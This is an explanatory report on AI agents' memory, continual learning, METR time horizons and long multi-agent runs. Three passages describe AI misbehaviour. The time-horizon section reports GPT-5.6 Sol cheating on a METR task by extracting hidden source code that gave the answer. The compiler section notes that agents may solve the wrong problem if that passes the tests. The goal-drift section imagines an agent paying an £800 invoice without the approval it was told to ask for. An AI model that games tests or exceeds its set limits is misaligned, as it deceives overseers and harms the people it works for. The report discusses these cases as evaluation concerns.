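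More specific instructions worked much better. The researchers told the agent to write a Python program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it in a folder under the rule's label, and try it first when that label appeared again. GPT-6 Luna then saved between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses, and GLM saved 74%. In the second half of the sequence, 74% of the puzzles GLM solved cost nothing, up from 23% when it chose its own notes.

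To check how much the improved instructions helped without memory, the researchers gave the same instructions to copies of GPT-6 Luna whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. Agents that kept the programs used 7.6 to 13.3 percentage points less of the budget than these copies, so most of the improvement came from memory.

A program has advantages over a written rule here because the agent can test it before saving it, can tell from the label exactly when to use it, and gets the same answer every time. If a note ends with advice to check the rule against an example, the agent still has to use an example, which the note was meant to make unnecessary.

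But the researchers, not the agents, recognized that these puzzles suited small programs. The experiment shows that the harnesses could store and reuse the right information once someone had specified it. It gives no reason to think that the agents would have worked out what to store on their own. A bakery's supplier files or a lawyer's cases may not have an equally convenient form.

Qwen saved almost nothing even with the instructions. When GLM wrote the notes and both models had the instructions, Qwen saved 34%. In 30 of the last 50 puzzles, Qwen opened GLM's program for the rule. The program gave the right answer for 27 of those puzzles, but Qwen solved only 17. In two cases it ran a correct program on a grid it had copied incorrectly. Qwen's saving rose to 64% when the researchers put all of GLM's files, about 89,000 tokens, into its prompt, so much of the problem had been that Qwen didn't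 look at the files.

### Rules the agents had never met

The notes did very little to improve puzzle-solving in general, as distinct from remembering a particular rule. GLM's own notes did eventually show a small benefit on new rules, which the researchers estimated at 8% (95% interval 3% to 12%) from 33 plays of the test by GLM with its notes and 29 by wiped copies.

The researchers also tried to help the agents build up general knowledge. All the rules are combinations of 160 basic operations, so an agent could in principle save those operations and combine them in new ways. When told to do this, GLM created a shared file of 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs each only called one function that contained the whole solution to a single puzzle. The researchers then gave GLM the operations behind the rules it had encountered, but it rarely used them and saved nothing.

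Gains from training the weights did carry over. After training on about 21,000 replies that GLM gave in situations Qwen had encountered, Qwen saved 29% on new rules and solved an average of 49 of the 100 puzzles, up from 19.

Part of that gain came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved about 31 of the puzzles without prime-agent and fewer with it, because with prime-agent it often failed to give a valid reply. But the 49 it solved after training is well above 31, so the training must have taught it something about the puzzles too. Learning from the games of two simulated users raised the saving on new rules to 40%, and adding two more users didn't raise it further.

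This method needs a stronger model to act as teacher, and a single training run cost $1,253. Training Qwen from the results of its own games did not work reliably, so the comparison doesn't show that updating weights works better than keeping notes when an agent can learn only from its own experience. Most of the models were also small, and the puzzles come from the easiest of the three ARC editions.

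### Which tasks came before

Every rule in Continual-ARC returns later, so earlier work is guaranteed to be useful. Many benchmarks put existing tasks in a row without this guarantee, which can make even an excellent memory appear useless.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared controlled and naive sequences of coding, research and language tasks. In the controlled sequences, later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, which the naive sequences don't ensure. The naive sequences revealed little difference between memory designs, while the controlled ones showed more clearly how the designs differed in learning new things. On naive sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents perform worse.

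Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, varied the history instead. To find out which tasks help with which others, they showed a model one task as a worked example and measured whether its score on another went up or down. Three models voted on each pair. The researchers then built sequences of 100 tasks in which 70% were either helpful or harmful to a chosen test task, and gave the agent that test task again every 6 to 12 tasks. The repeats did not update its memory, so any change in the score came from the tasks in between or from chance.

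The table shows how much each of eight memory systems changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average performance, in percentage points, compared with no memory. The code tasks need a single reply, while the tool tasks take several turns.

| System | What it keeps | Code, helpful history | Code, harmful history | Tools, helpful history | Tools, harmful history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Records of similar tasks | −0.2 | −0.3 | +2.7 | +2.3 |
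| HippoRAG-v2 | Linked records | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| CLIN | Rules about cause and effect | −1.3 | −0.6 | +3.5 | +3.4 |
| AWM | Workflows | −4.6 | −5.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| SimpleMem | Condensed guidance | −1.2 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| MemRL | Memories rated by reward | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | +3.8 | +3.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | +0.6 | +1.8 | −1.7 | −2.2 |

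The type of task affected these averages far more than the type of history did. AutoSkill was the best system for code and slightly harmful for tool use, and CLIN was the reverse. Only MemRL helped in all four conditions. A company that chose a memory system based on its coding results could easily make its customer service agent worse.

The history had a larger effect on forgetting, at least for code. Yang and colleagues measure forgetting against the agent's score after a short warm-up on helpful tasks:

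forgetting = average of max(0, warm-up score − later score)

HippoRAG-v2's forgetting rose from 5.3 points after helpful histories to 16.2 after harmful ones. In tool use, however, seven of the eight systems forgot slightly less after the supposedly harmful histories. The "helpful" and "harmful" labels come from showing a model one example at a time, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when an agent draws on dozens of past tasks.

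This measure counts drops in score and ignores rises, so a score that only fluctuates will still show forgetting. Yang and colleagues report the rises separately, and subtracting the drops from them gives the net change. HippoRAG-v2 on code has a net gain of 5.0 points after helpful histories and a net loss of 10.2 after harmful ones, so in this case the effect of the history is more than noise.

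Yang and colleagues also designed a filter that selects which past items the agent sees for each new task. They report that it reduced forgetting in every setting and improved later performance in most.

### Saved skills and professional work

An agent may not need notes if its whole history fits in its context. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks in each of five fields, from law to office work, ordered from easier to harder. After each task, the agent received feedback and could create or revise skills, which are written instructions for later use. In the comparison run, the researchers reset the agent's history and skills before every task. The table averages the published scores over the five fields.

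| Model | Reset before each task | History and skills kept | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.210 | 0.279 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.557 | 0.641 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.552 | 0.612 | 14 |

Experience helped all three models, but the skills added little further benefit. In a further test on law, finance and healthcare, the two newer models averaged 0.465 when reset, 0.569 with only their history and feedback, and 0.568 when they also maintained skills. The skills were better for repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while history and feedback alone were often better for open-ended questions.

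Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format rather than gaining expertise. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions that needed an exact answer, and feedback on a few answers could teach a model that format without teaching it any medicine.

GPT-4o wrote more skills than the newer models and reused them less often. A growing library can therefore be a sign that an agent is recording each task as a special case. Someone checking a log should count how often the agent reopens a skill and check whether it performs better when it does.

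*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer pieces of professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. Later assignments depend on files, preferences and methods from earlier ones. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finishing all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, passed 33.2% of the assignments.

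These scores measure how far agents get when later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent that fails the first assignment also loses the other four, however well it might have learned from them. Every system kept its memory throughout, with no stateless run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 47.7% comes from learning.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published its own memory tests in November 2026. One used the database task from Continual Learning Bench, in which an agent answers 40 questions with as few queries as possible. Unconfirmed figures put Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. If Anthropic kept the original scoring, the maximum is 1.0, and the normalised gain is

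(0.838 − 0.655) / (1.0 − 0.655) = 53%

Measured against 0.93, the ceiling for an agent that makes one query per question, the gain would be 66%.

Claude also kept notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red, and in one of them it recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent, retells the episode from Anthropic's account. Relying on the note, Claude left the building, assumed the mountain was behind it, and jumped off a ledge it could not climb back up, landing on the route it had come from. In an offline review, Claude compared the note with the session log and corrected it. It then went back through the cave and reached the next city.

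The review worked because the log recorded where Claude had actually been. Rereading the notes alone would not have revealed the error. A log also would not help much with something the agent had never tested, such as the guess about limited moves in the puzzle game.

One Pokémon run reportedly ended with about 413 memory files and one badge, and another with about 10 files and four badges. These counts are unconfirmed as well. They fit the pattern of GPT-4o's large and little-used skill library, but they do not show that having fewer files caused the better result, because an agent may write more notes when it is stuck.

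Progress in Pokémon also depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini became the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue, after people had repeatedly improved its harness.

A single run can show that something is possible. If its log contains the wrong note, the wrong turn that followed, the correction and the successful second attempt, it is good evidence of how that one mistake was made and repaired. But one run can't show how often reviews find errors, or how often they replace a correct note with a wrong one. GLM's savings in three runs through the same Continual-ARC puzzles were 12%, 29% and 37%, which shows how much luck alone can change a result. Developers also choose which runs to publish. A stronger test would be to run the same model and harness through the game many times,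 with and without the notes, and then give each run's files to new copies of the agent to see which set helped more.

### Newer models, and the case for plain context

On the database questions, Opus 5.5 gained 0.183 per question from memory, about half the 0.346 that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained in the original tests. Opus's normalised gain would be higher, at 53% against 43.6%, but that is because its much higher starting score left less room to improve, so it isn't evidence that memory helps newer models more. The two tests may also have used different harnesses, which makes even the comparison of absolute gains uncertain.

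We still have good reason to expect stronger models to get more from memory, because using it requires judging what will matter later, noticing when a note applies, and applying it correctly. GLM wrote useful rules where Qwen did not, and Qwen failed to make good use of correct programs that GLM had written for it. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models in three harnesses and also found that they differed widely in how they used the same memory. Yet in prime-agent, GLM made notes permanent without being asked, while GPT-6 Luna did so only after the researchers told it to save things. In ContinualSkillBench, GPT-5.3-Codex gained more than Claude Opus 4.7 from a nearly identical starting point. A model's fit with its harness seems to matter as much as its recency.

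Most of these results agree with Asawa and colleagues, who found that dedicated memory systems did no better than a plain history in the context. With a plain history, agents don't have to decide what to save or find it again later, which are the steps where the agents in Continual-ARC most often failed. The example cache beat the agents' notes for the same reason, and Qwen did far better with every file in its prompt than when it had to open the right one itself.

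The advantage of keeping the plain history lasts only while the history fits in the context window and stays relevant. Lenton and colleagues also ran all 200 puzzles in one long conversation. Compaction erased what the agents had learned, and two of the harnesses performed worse as the context grew. The Meta study found much the same when it mixed unrelated tasks in a single history. For a few dozen similar tasks, the plain history is the baseline a memory system has to beat. Beyond that, an agent needs notes that it has checked and labelled so that it will recognise them when the task comes back.

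## Running agents for days or weeks

Most tests in the last section used sequences of short tasks. Companies also run agents for days at a time, and they refer to three different lengths of time when describing the results: how long a person would need for the task, how long the agent runs, and how long it keeps improving.

The bakery's agent might reconcile a year of accounts in ten minutes, a job that would take the bookkeeper two days. It might then spend a month entering invoices that would each take her one minute. A job can therefore be long in human time or in running time, and neither length shows whether the agent is better at the end than it was at the start.

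### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

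1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task in six independent runs.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

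odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are 1, or 50%.

In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The commentator Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it succeeds on 80% of tasks that are about four hours long. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would be 1, and the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it can't measure them accurately with its tasks.

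When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding a model's limit requires enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, so the margin of error is very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

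The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in them might cut the longest horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. But METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the growth rate is better established than any single horizon.

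A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

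Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

METR has since added tasks that are much longer and more open-ended. It published results in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs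 useful.

### Why a 16-hour horizon is not a 16-hour run

METR states that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast would need four hours for a task that takes a person 16.

An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. The bakery agent's month of invoices is likewise a one-minute task repeated many times. METR counts a task as long when its parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

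A horizon doesn't measure learning either. It is a stateless score, in the terms used earlier, because the six runs are independent and a lesson from the first cannot help in the second. A model could have a horizon of 100 hours without learning anything from experience.

Horizons also do not carry over from one kind of work to another. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

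Agents' total working hours don't show how long any one agent ran, so running time has to be measured separately. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says that agents at the company went from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous work, so 5.7 of them come to about 46 hours. That is longer than a day, so the figure must combine the hours of agents working at the same time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once.

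Companies report long single runs. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked unaided for more than 30 hours to build a chat application similar to Slack. This figure can't be compared with a 30-hour horizon because it measures only how long Claude ran.

### The horizon against real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison between METR's curve and ordinary work. Between March and October, the share of tasks that the company's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight. With a horizon of 16 hours and k equal to 1, the curve predicts 80% to 89% for the shorter tasks and 67% to 80% for the longer ones.

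Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's professionals start with no knowledge of the project, like new employees. If a researcher who knows the project works five times as fast, an OpenAI task of four to eight hours would take METR's professionals 20 to 40 hours. The curve would then predict 29% to 44%, which fits the actual 35%. For the shorter tasks, it would predict 44% to 62%, which fits the actual 46%.

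But the same explanation doesn't work for easy tasks. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The four hours from METR's tests is 15 times as long, and Naam cites a difference of at most a factor of ten between experts and METR's professionals. In real work, agents must often fail at short tasks for reasons that have little to do with the tasks' length.

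Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March may not be due entirely to better models.

### How to keep a run going

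A model's context window fills up long before a week of work is over. One remedy is compaction, which lets a single session continue but can lose important details, as it did in the long conversations of Continual-ARC.

Another approach is to end the session and start a new one. Everything the next session needs must then be in files. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives the most detailed account of it. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents work on the same program, each repeating the following loop.

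1. A new session starts in a clean environment with the same written instructions. The agent copies the current code and reads the progress files to find out where things stand.
2. The agent chooses a task and claims it by writing a small file with the task's name. If another agent has already claimed that task, it has to choose again.
3. It does the work and runs the tests.
4. It merges its changes with those of the other agents, updates the shared code and removes its claim.
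5. The session ends, and the harness starts the next one.

The agents coordinated only through the files, and none of them was in charge. When an agent got stuck, it often kept a list of failed approaches, which kept the next session from repeating them.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. With no person watching, an agent can judge its progress only by the tests, and it will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes them. Carlini had the tests print only a few lines, because long output fills the context window. He also added a fast mode that runs a random 1% or 10% of the cases, because Claude has no sense of time and could spend hours running tests.

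Adding agents helps only if the work can be split into separate tasks. At first hundreds of separate tests were failing, and each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively a single task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

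People therefore remain part of long runs even when they write none of the code. Here a person noticed that the agents were stuck, worked out why, and redesigned the test. A report of an "autonomous" run should list every such intervention, including restarts after a crash. (On one occasion, Claude accidentally shut down the loop that was running it.)

### What two weeks of work produced

The compiler project ran for two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million.

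The two-week project took about 2,000 sessions. If all 16 agents ran around the clock, they worked for about 5,400 hours in total, so the average session lasted under three hours. The project therefore needed agents that could do a few hours of useful work from a set of files, but no single agent had to work coherently for the full two weeks.

The result was a compiler of 100,000 lines that can build Linux for three types of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can compile the game Doom. It also has serious gaps. Its code for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors exceeded 60 kilobytes, well over the limit of 32, so it calls GCC for that stage. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, known for his work on the LLVM compiler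 tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini's account is strong evidence that agents can build something large by continuing each other's work across sessions, but much weaker evidence that they learned. The compiler improved, but every session started with the same model and an empty context. The progress files may have made later sessions more effective, while the growing codebase may have made them less so. To separate these effects, Carlini would have had to start some late sessions with the code but without the progress files. He also didn't give a single agent the same $20,000 budget, so we don't know how much using 16 agents helped, beyond the time they must have saved while the work was easy to divide.

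### How long work goes wrong

Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke parts of the compiler that already worked. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but he could not fix several of the remaining faults. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

This decline came from the state of the work, not from an overfull context, since every session was new. A program of 100,000 lines has more parts for a change to break, and Carlini had noticed that agents often write code that duplicates what the program already has. He gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, studies the same problem and finds that the code gets worse with successive changes.

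A simple model shows how small errors can add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. If p is 99%, that chance is 37% after 100 steps. If tests catch and repair nine in ten errors, the effective rate per step rises to 99.9%, and the chance of success is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Real failures are less random than this. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips caused most failures, the results would be mixed on nearly all the tasks. Running the agent again on the tasks it always fails wastes money, and completing them requires a better model, better information or a different division of the work.

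Goal drift is a gradual departure from the original instructions. Suppose the bakery's owner tells the agent on the first day to ask before it pays any invoice above £500. Three weeks later, the agent pays one for £800 without asking. Compaction may have dropped the rule, or the rule may still be in the agent's context but carry less weight than the hundreds of payments since. A tester can tell these two causes apart by restating the rule in a copy of the session. If the copy follows the rule, a permanent reminder in the instructions should help. Carlini's harness supplied the same instructions to every session, which protects against losing them to compaction.

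During a long run, an agent's test scores may also rise while its work gets worse. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result, not just whether it passes automatic tests.

### Plotting quality against time

A tester can see whether an agent improves or declines by measuring it at regular intervals on work of constant difficulty. For the bakery, the tester could use 100 test invoices at the end of each week. The tester makes a copy of the agent, lets the copy enter the invoices, and then deletes it so that the original can't learn from the test. Two more copies help show where any change comes from. One starts a new session with the same files, and the other has no files. The table gives invented results.

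| End of week | Same session continued (%) | New session, same files (%) | New session, no files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 83 | 80 |
| 2 | 84 | 86 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 88 | 79 |
| 4 | 74 | 89 | 80 |

The gap between the last two columns grows from 3 points to 9, which shows that the files are becoming more useful. The long session is getting worse, falling from 84% to 74% while a new session with the same files keeps improving, so the bakery should restart the agent every week or two. If the middle column had also fallen, the files would be the likely cause. A fall in all three columns would suggest a harder test or a change in the model.

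A software project needs at least two curves, one for the total number of passing tests and one for the share of previously passing tests that still pass. If 600 tests pass on day 5 and 900 on day 10, 60 of the original 600 may have stopped working, and only the second curve would show it. Tokens used per newly passing test make a useful third curve, since a rise is often the earliest sign that the code has become hard to change. Some of the tests should stay hidden from the agents.

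In simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench, where an agent runs an imaginary vending machine, the agent can get through months of trading without running for months. Weekly profit is more useful to plot than the bank balance, which keeps rising even if the agent earns $100 a week in the first month and only $20 a week in the sixth. If weekly profit falls, running a simple fixed strategy with the same customers shows whether the market became harder for everyone.

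Each curve should be the average of several runs, including failed ones. If 10 agents start and the 4 worst go bankrupt by month three, leaving those 4 out will raise the average even if none of the others has improved.

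## Sharing memory between agents

The bakery's agent can run for months and still learn only from its own invoices. If ten bakeries buy from the same mill, correcting one bakery's agent could keep the other nine from making the same mistake, but only if the lesson is passed from that agent's memory to the others in a form they can use.

### Ways to pass a lesson on

There are four common arrangements, and many systems combine them.

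- In a common log, every agent records what it did and the others search the records. The agents that wrote the Stainless wiki coordinated this way. A log keeps the details, but each reader has to work out which entries matter.
- A curated bank holds short lessons drawn from those records. It is quicker to read than a log, but whoever writes the lessons may leave out the detail that someone needs.
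- A broadcast puts each new lesson in every agent's context at once, so no search can miss it. The cost grows with the group. If each agent sends 20 lessons of 100 tokens, ten agents fill 20,000 tokens of every context window, and 100 agents fill 200,000.
- A router reads each new task and decides which stored experience to attach to it.

A curated bank needs the most work. One agent's memory already involves writing and retrieving, and sharing adds two steps in between.

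1. Write. After a task, a model turns the record into a lesson and notes when it applies and where it came from.
2. Check. A program, a model or a person tests the lesson before other agents can see it.
3. Merge. Software combines duplicates and separates lessons that look alike but apply in different conditions.
4. Retrieve. An agent with a new task receives the few lessons that fit, or none.

*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses two small models to build such a bank for questions about images. One writes and revises lessons. The other files them in a tree, where several related lessons can become a general rule, and later picks out what suits a new question. On ParseBench, a test of reading documents, Codex with the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 57.1 without memory and 67.3 with the tree. With a plain list of lessons from the same questions, it scored only 52.2, so an unorganised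 bank can be worse than no bank.

### How many lessons a larger team finds

Agents doing similar work will often learn the same things. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely lessons to learn about suppliers' invoices, and each agent independently finds 50. One agent misses a given lesson with probability 0.95, and n agents all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The expected number of distinct lessons is

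1,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

Ten agents find about 401 lessons and 100 agents find about 994. That makes the output of 100 agents about 20 times that of one agent, before accounting for any errors. The hundredth agent adds less than a third of a lesson on average.

In practice, agents are more likely to find some lessons than others. They will find the common ones repeatedly and may all miss the rare ones, which increases the overlap. Dividing up the work reduces the overlap. If 20 agents each searched a different part of the subject, they could find all 1,000 lessons without duplicating any.

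A single agent that did all ten agents' jobs one after another would also find about 401 lessons. The team's advantage in this example is finishing in a tenth of the time. A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent and the team the same number of tasks as well as the same budget.

### Adding agents and adding experience

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, studied both ways of expanding a system. They tested teams of agents with assigned roles on 100 coding, 100 research and 100 database tasks from the MultiAgentBench benchmark.

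The memory system LLMA-Mem keeps records of past tasks, reusable procedures, and notes on which agents are good at what. After every five tasks, it groups similar records and writes a procedure if at least two successful tasks support one. For a new task, an agent sees the three items that rank highest on relevance and past success. In the main tests, each agent's memory was private, so agents could share lessons only by messaging teammates while they worked.

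Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every team's results and communication, including those of the teams that ran on Claude. The two grades count equally. The table gives each team's lifetime score, which is the mean of its running average over the whole sequence. In each cell, the first number is the score without memory and the second is with LLMA-Mem.

| Model | Coding | Research | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
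| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.4 → 54.0 | 76.9 → 77.8 | 77.4 → 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.3 → 53.5 | 65.9 → 71.9 | 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 50.1 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.0 → 49.4 | 72.1 → 73.5 | 67.9 → 71.1 |

LLMA-Mem raised the score in 11 of the 12 cases, and the median change across all 12 was a gain of 1.2 points. Two older memory systems, MARBLE and A-Mem, helped in only five and six cases. Both used more tokens than LLMA-Mem, up to 2.7 times as many.

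The lifetime score is a poor measure of learning, because early tasks enter many more of the running averages than late ones. In a sequence of 100, the first ten tasks carry about a third of the weight and the last ten carry less than 1%. A large improvement towards the end would barely raise a team's score.

Wu and colleagues studied team size by running teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. Every team used LLMA-Mem. The task score in the table is the grade for the result alone.

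| Model | Lifetime score with 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 agents | Task score with 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 agents | Tokens per task, 1 agent → 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 / 59.0 / 62.6 / 62.2 | 77.1 / 76.9 / 77.3 / 78.2 | 54,000 → 344,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 / 54.5 / 57.8 / 58.8 | 72.1 / 72.4 / 73.8 / 73.3 | 41,000 → 274,000 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.6 / 34.5 / 43.3 / 55.1 | 61.0 / 58.0 / 63.3 / 75.7 | 44,000 → 275,000 |
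| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 / 59.2 / 58.5 / 61.0 | 72.3 / 72.9 / 70.0 / 71.7 | 45,000 → 228,000 |

Larger teams usually had higher lifetime scores. Wu and colleagues emphasise the exceptions, such as five Claude agents beating seven, and conclude that a smaller team can win when memory helps it reuse experience. The experiment does not show that memory explains the exceptions, because every team had the same memory and no team ran without it. The score differences in the two exceptions they highlight are also less than one point, on only 16 tasks.

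The task scores are more informative than the lifetime scores. For three of the four models, the grader rated the work of seven agents within 1.3 points of a single agent's, though the seven used five to seven times as many tokens. Much of the rise in those models' lifetime scores came from the grade for communication, which means little for an agent working alone. Only Qwen3-next-80B did much better work in a large team.

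This study tested a single agent with the same memory, which is rare, but did not give it as many tokens as seven agents used. Scores rose over the sequence of tasks for every model and team size, which Wu and colleagues attribute to experience. The later tasks may simply have been easier, and the study lacks the memory-free runs at each team size needed to check this.

### Sharing reflections on failures

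*SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) tested sharing reflections among several different models that explore possible next steps towards a solution. When an attempt fails, one model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the harness adds it to every model's prompt. Each model keeps only a fixed number of the most recent reflections.

In tests with three small open models, Zhu and colleagues switched off the sharing. Accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, fell from 59% to 45%, the success rate in a simulated online shop fell from 56% to 46%, and the share of programming problems solved fell from 92.7% to 87.1%. Because they switched off the whole mechanism, the losses could come from having no reflections at all rather than from missing those of other models.

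They also ran the system with a single model that read its own reflections. GPT-4 alone answered 76% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 79% when it worked with two other large models. In the shop, GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time alone and 62% with two much weaker models. A single agent could therefore get most of the system's benefit.

In the HotpotQA test, the models got immediate feedback on whether an answer was right and could try again. Reflections helped them retry the same question, which is easier than learning something that helps with the next question.

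### Whether another agent's lessons are as good as one's own

*EpiCon* bases its strongest claim for collective learning on an exchange between two harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness, both running Qwen3.8-27B. One harness built a bank of lessons from 1,000 questions. The other used the bank on 1,000 different questions and added its own lessons. *EpiCon* then tested the first harness on 4,388 new questions from 11 benchmarks, with the original bank and with the expanded one.

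The expanded bank raised Codex's average from 53.5 to 55.7 and DeepSeek-Harness's from 53.4 to 56.6, gains of 2.1 and 3.2 points before rounding. But the expanded bank drew on twice as many questions. Zeng and colleagues did not have the first harness answer the second thousand questions itself, which would have tested a single system with the same amount of memory. The gain may therefore come from having more experience, regardless of which harness provided it.

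One benchmark, which asks questions about long documents, also accounts for 60% of Codex's gain. Codex scored 79.5 on it without memory, 66.1 with its original memory bank and 80.3 with the bank expanded to include the other harness's lessons. Most of the increase from 66.1 to 80.3 therefore recovered what Codex had lost by using its own lessons.

Another experiment in the paper allows a fairer comparison, although Zeng and colleagues do not present it as one. They gave two other systems the bank that Codex built with Qwen. Each of these systems had also built its own bank from the same 1,000 questions. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

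| System | No memory | Its own bank | Codex and Qwen's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Harness with Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Codex with Gemma4-31B | 44.0 | 48.2 | 47.2 |

One system scored about a point higher with the borrowed bank, and the other scored about a point lower. When the number of questions was equal, lessons from another system were about as useful as a system's own. A new agent can therefore start with an existing bank instead of building one, but these results are not evidence that mixing sources is better in itself.

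### Deciding who sees what

Lessons that are true and well written can still hurt an agent's performance. Codex had been stronger than DeepSeek-Harness on ParseBench, but its score fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek-Harness added lessons to Codex's bank.

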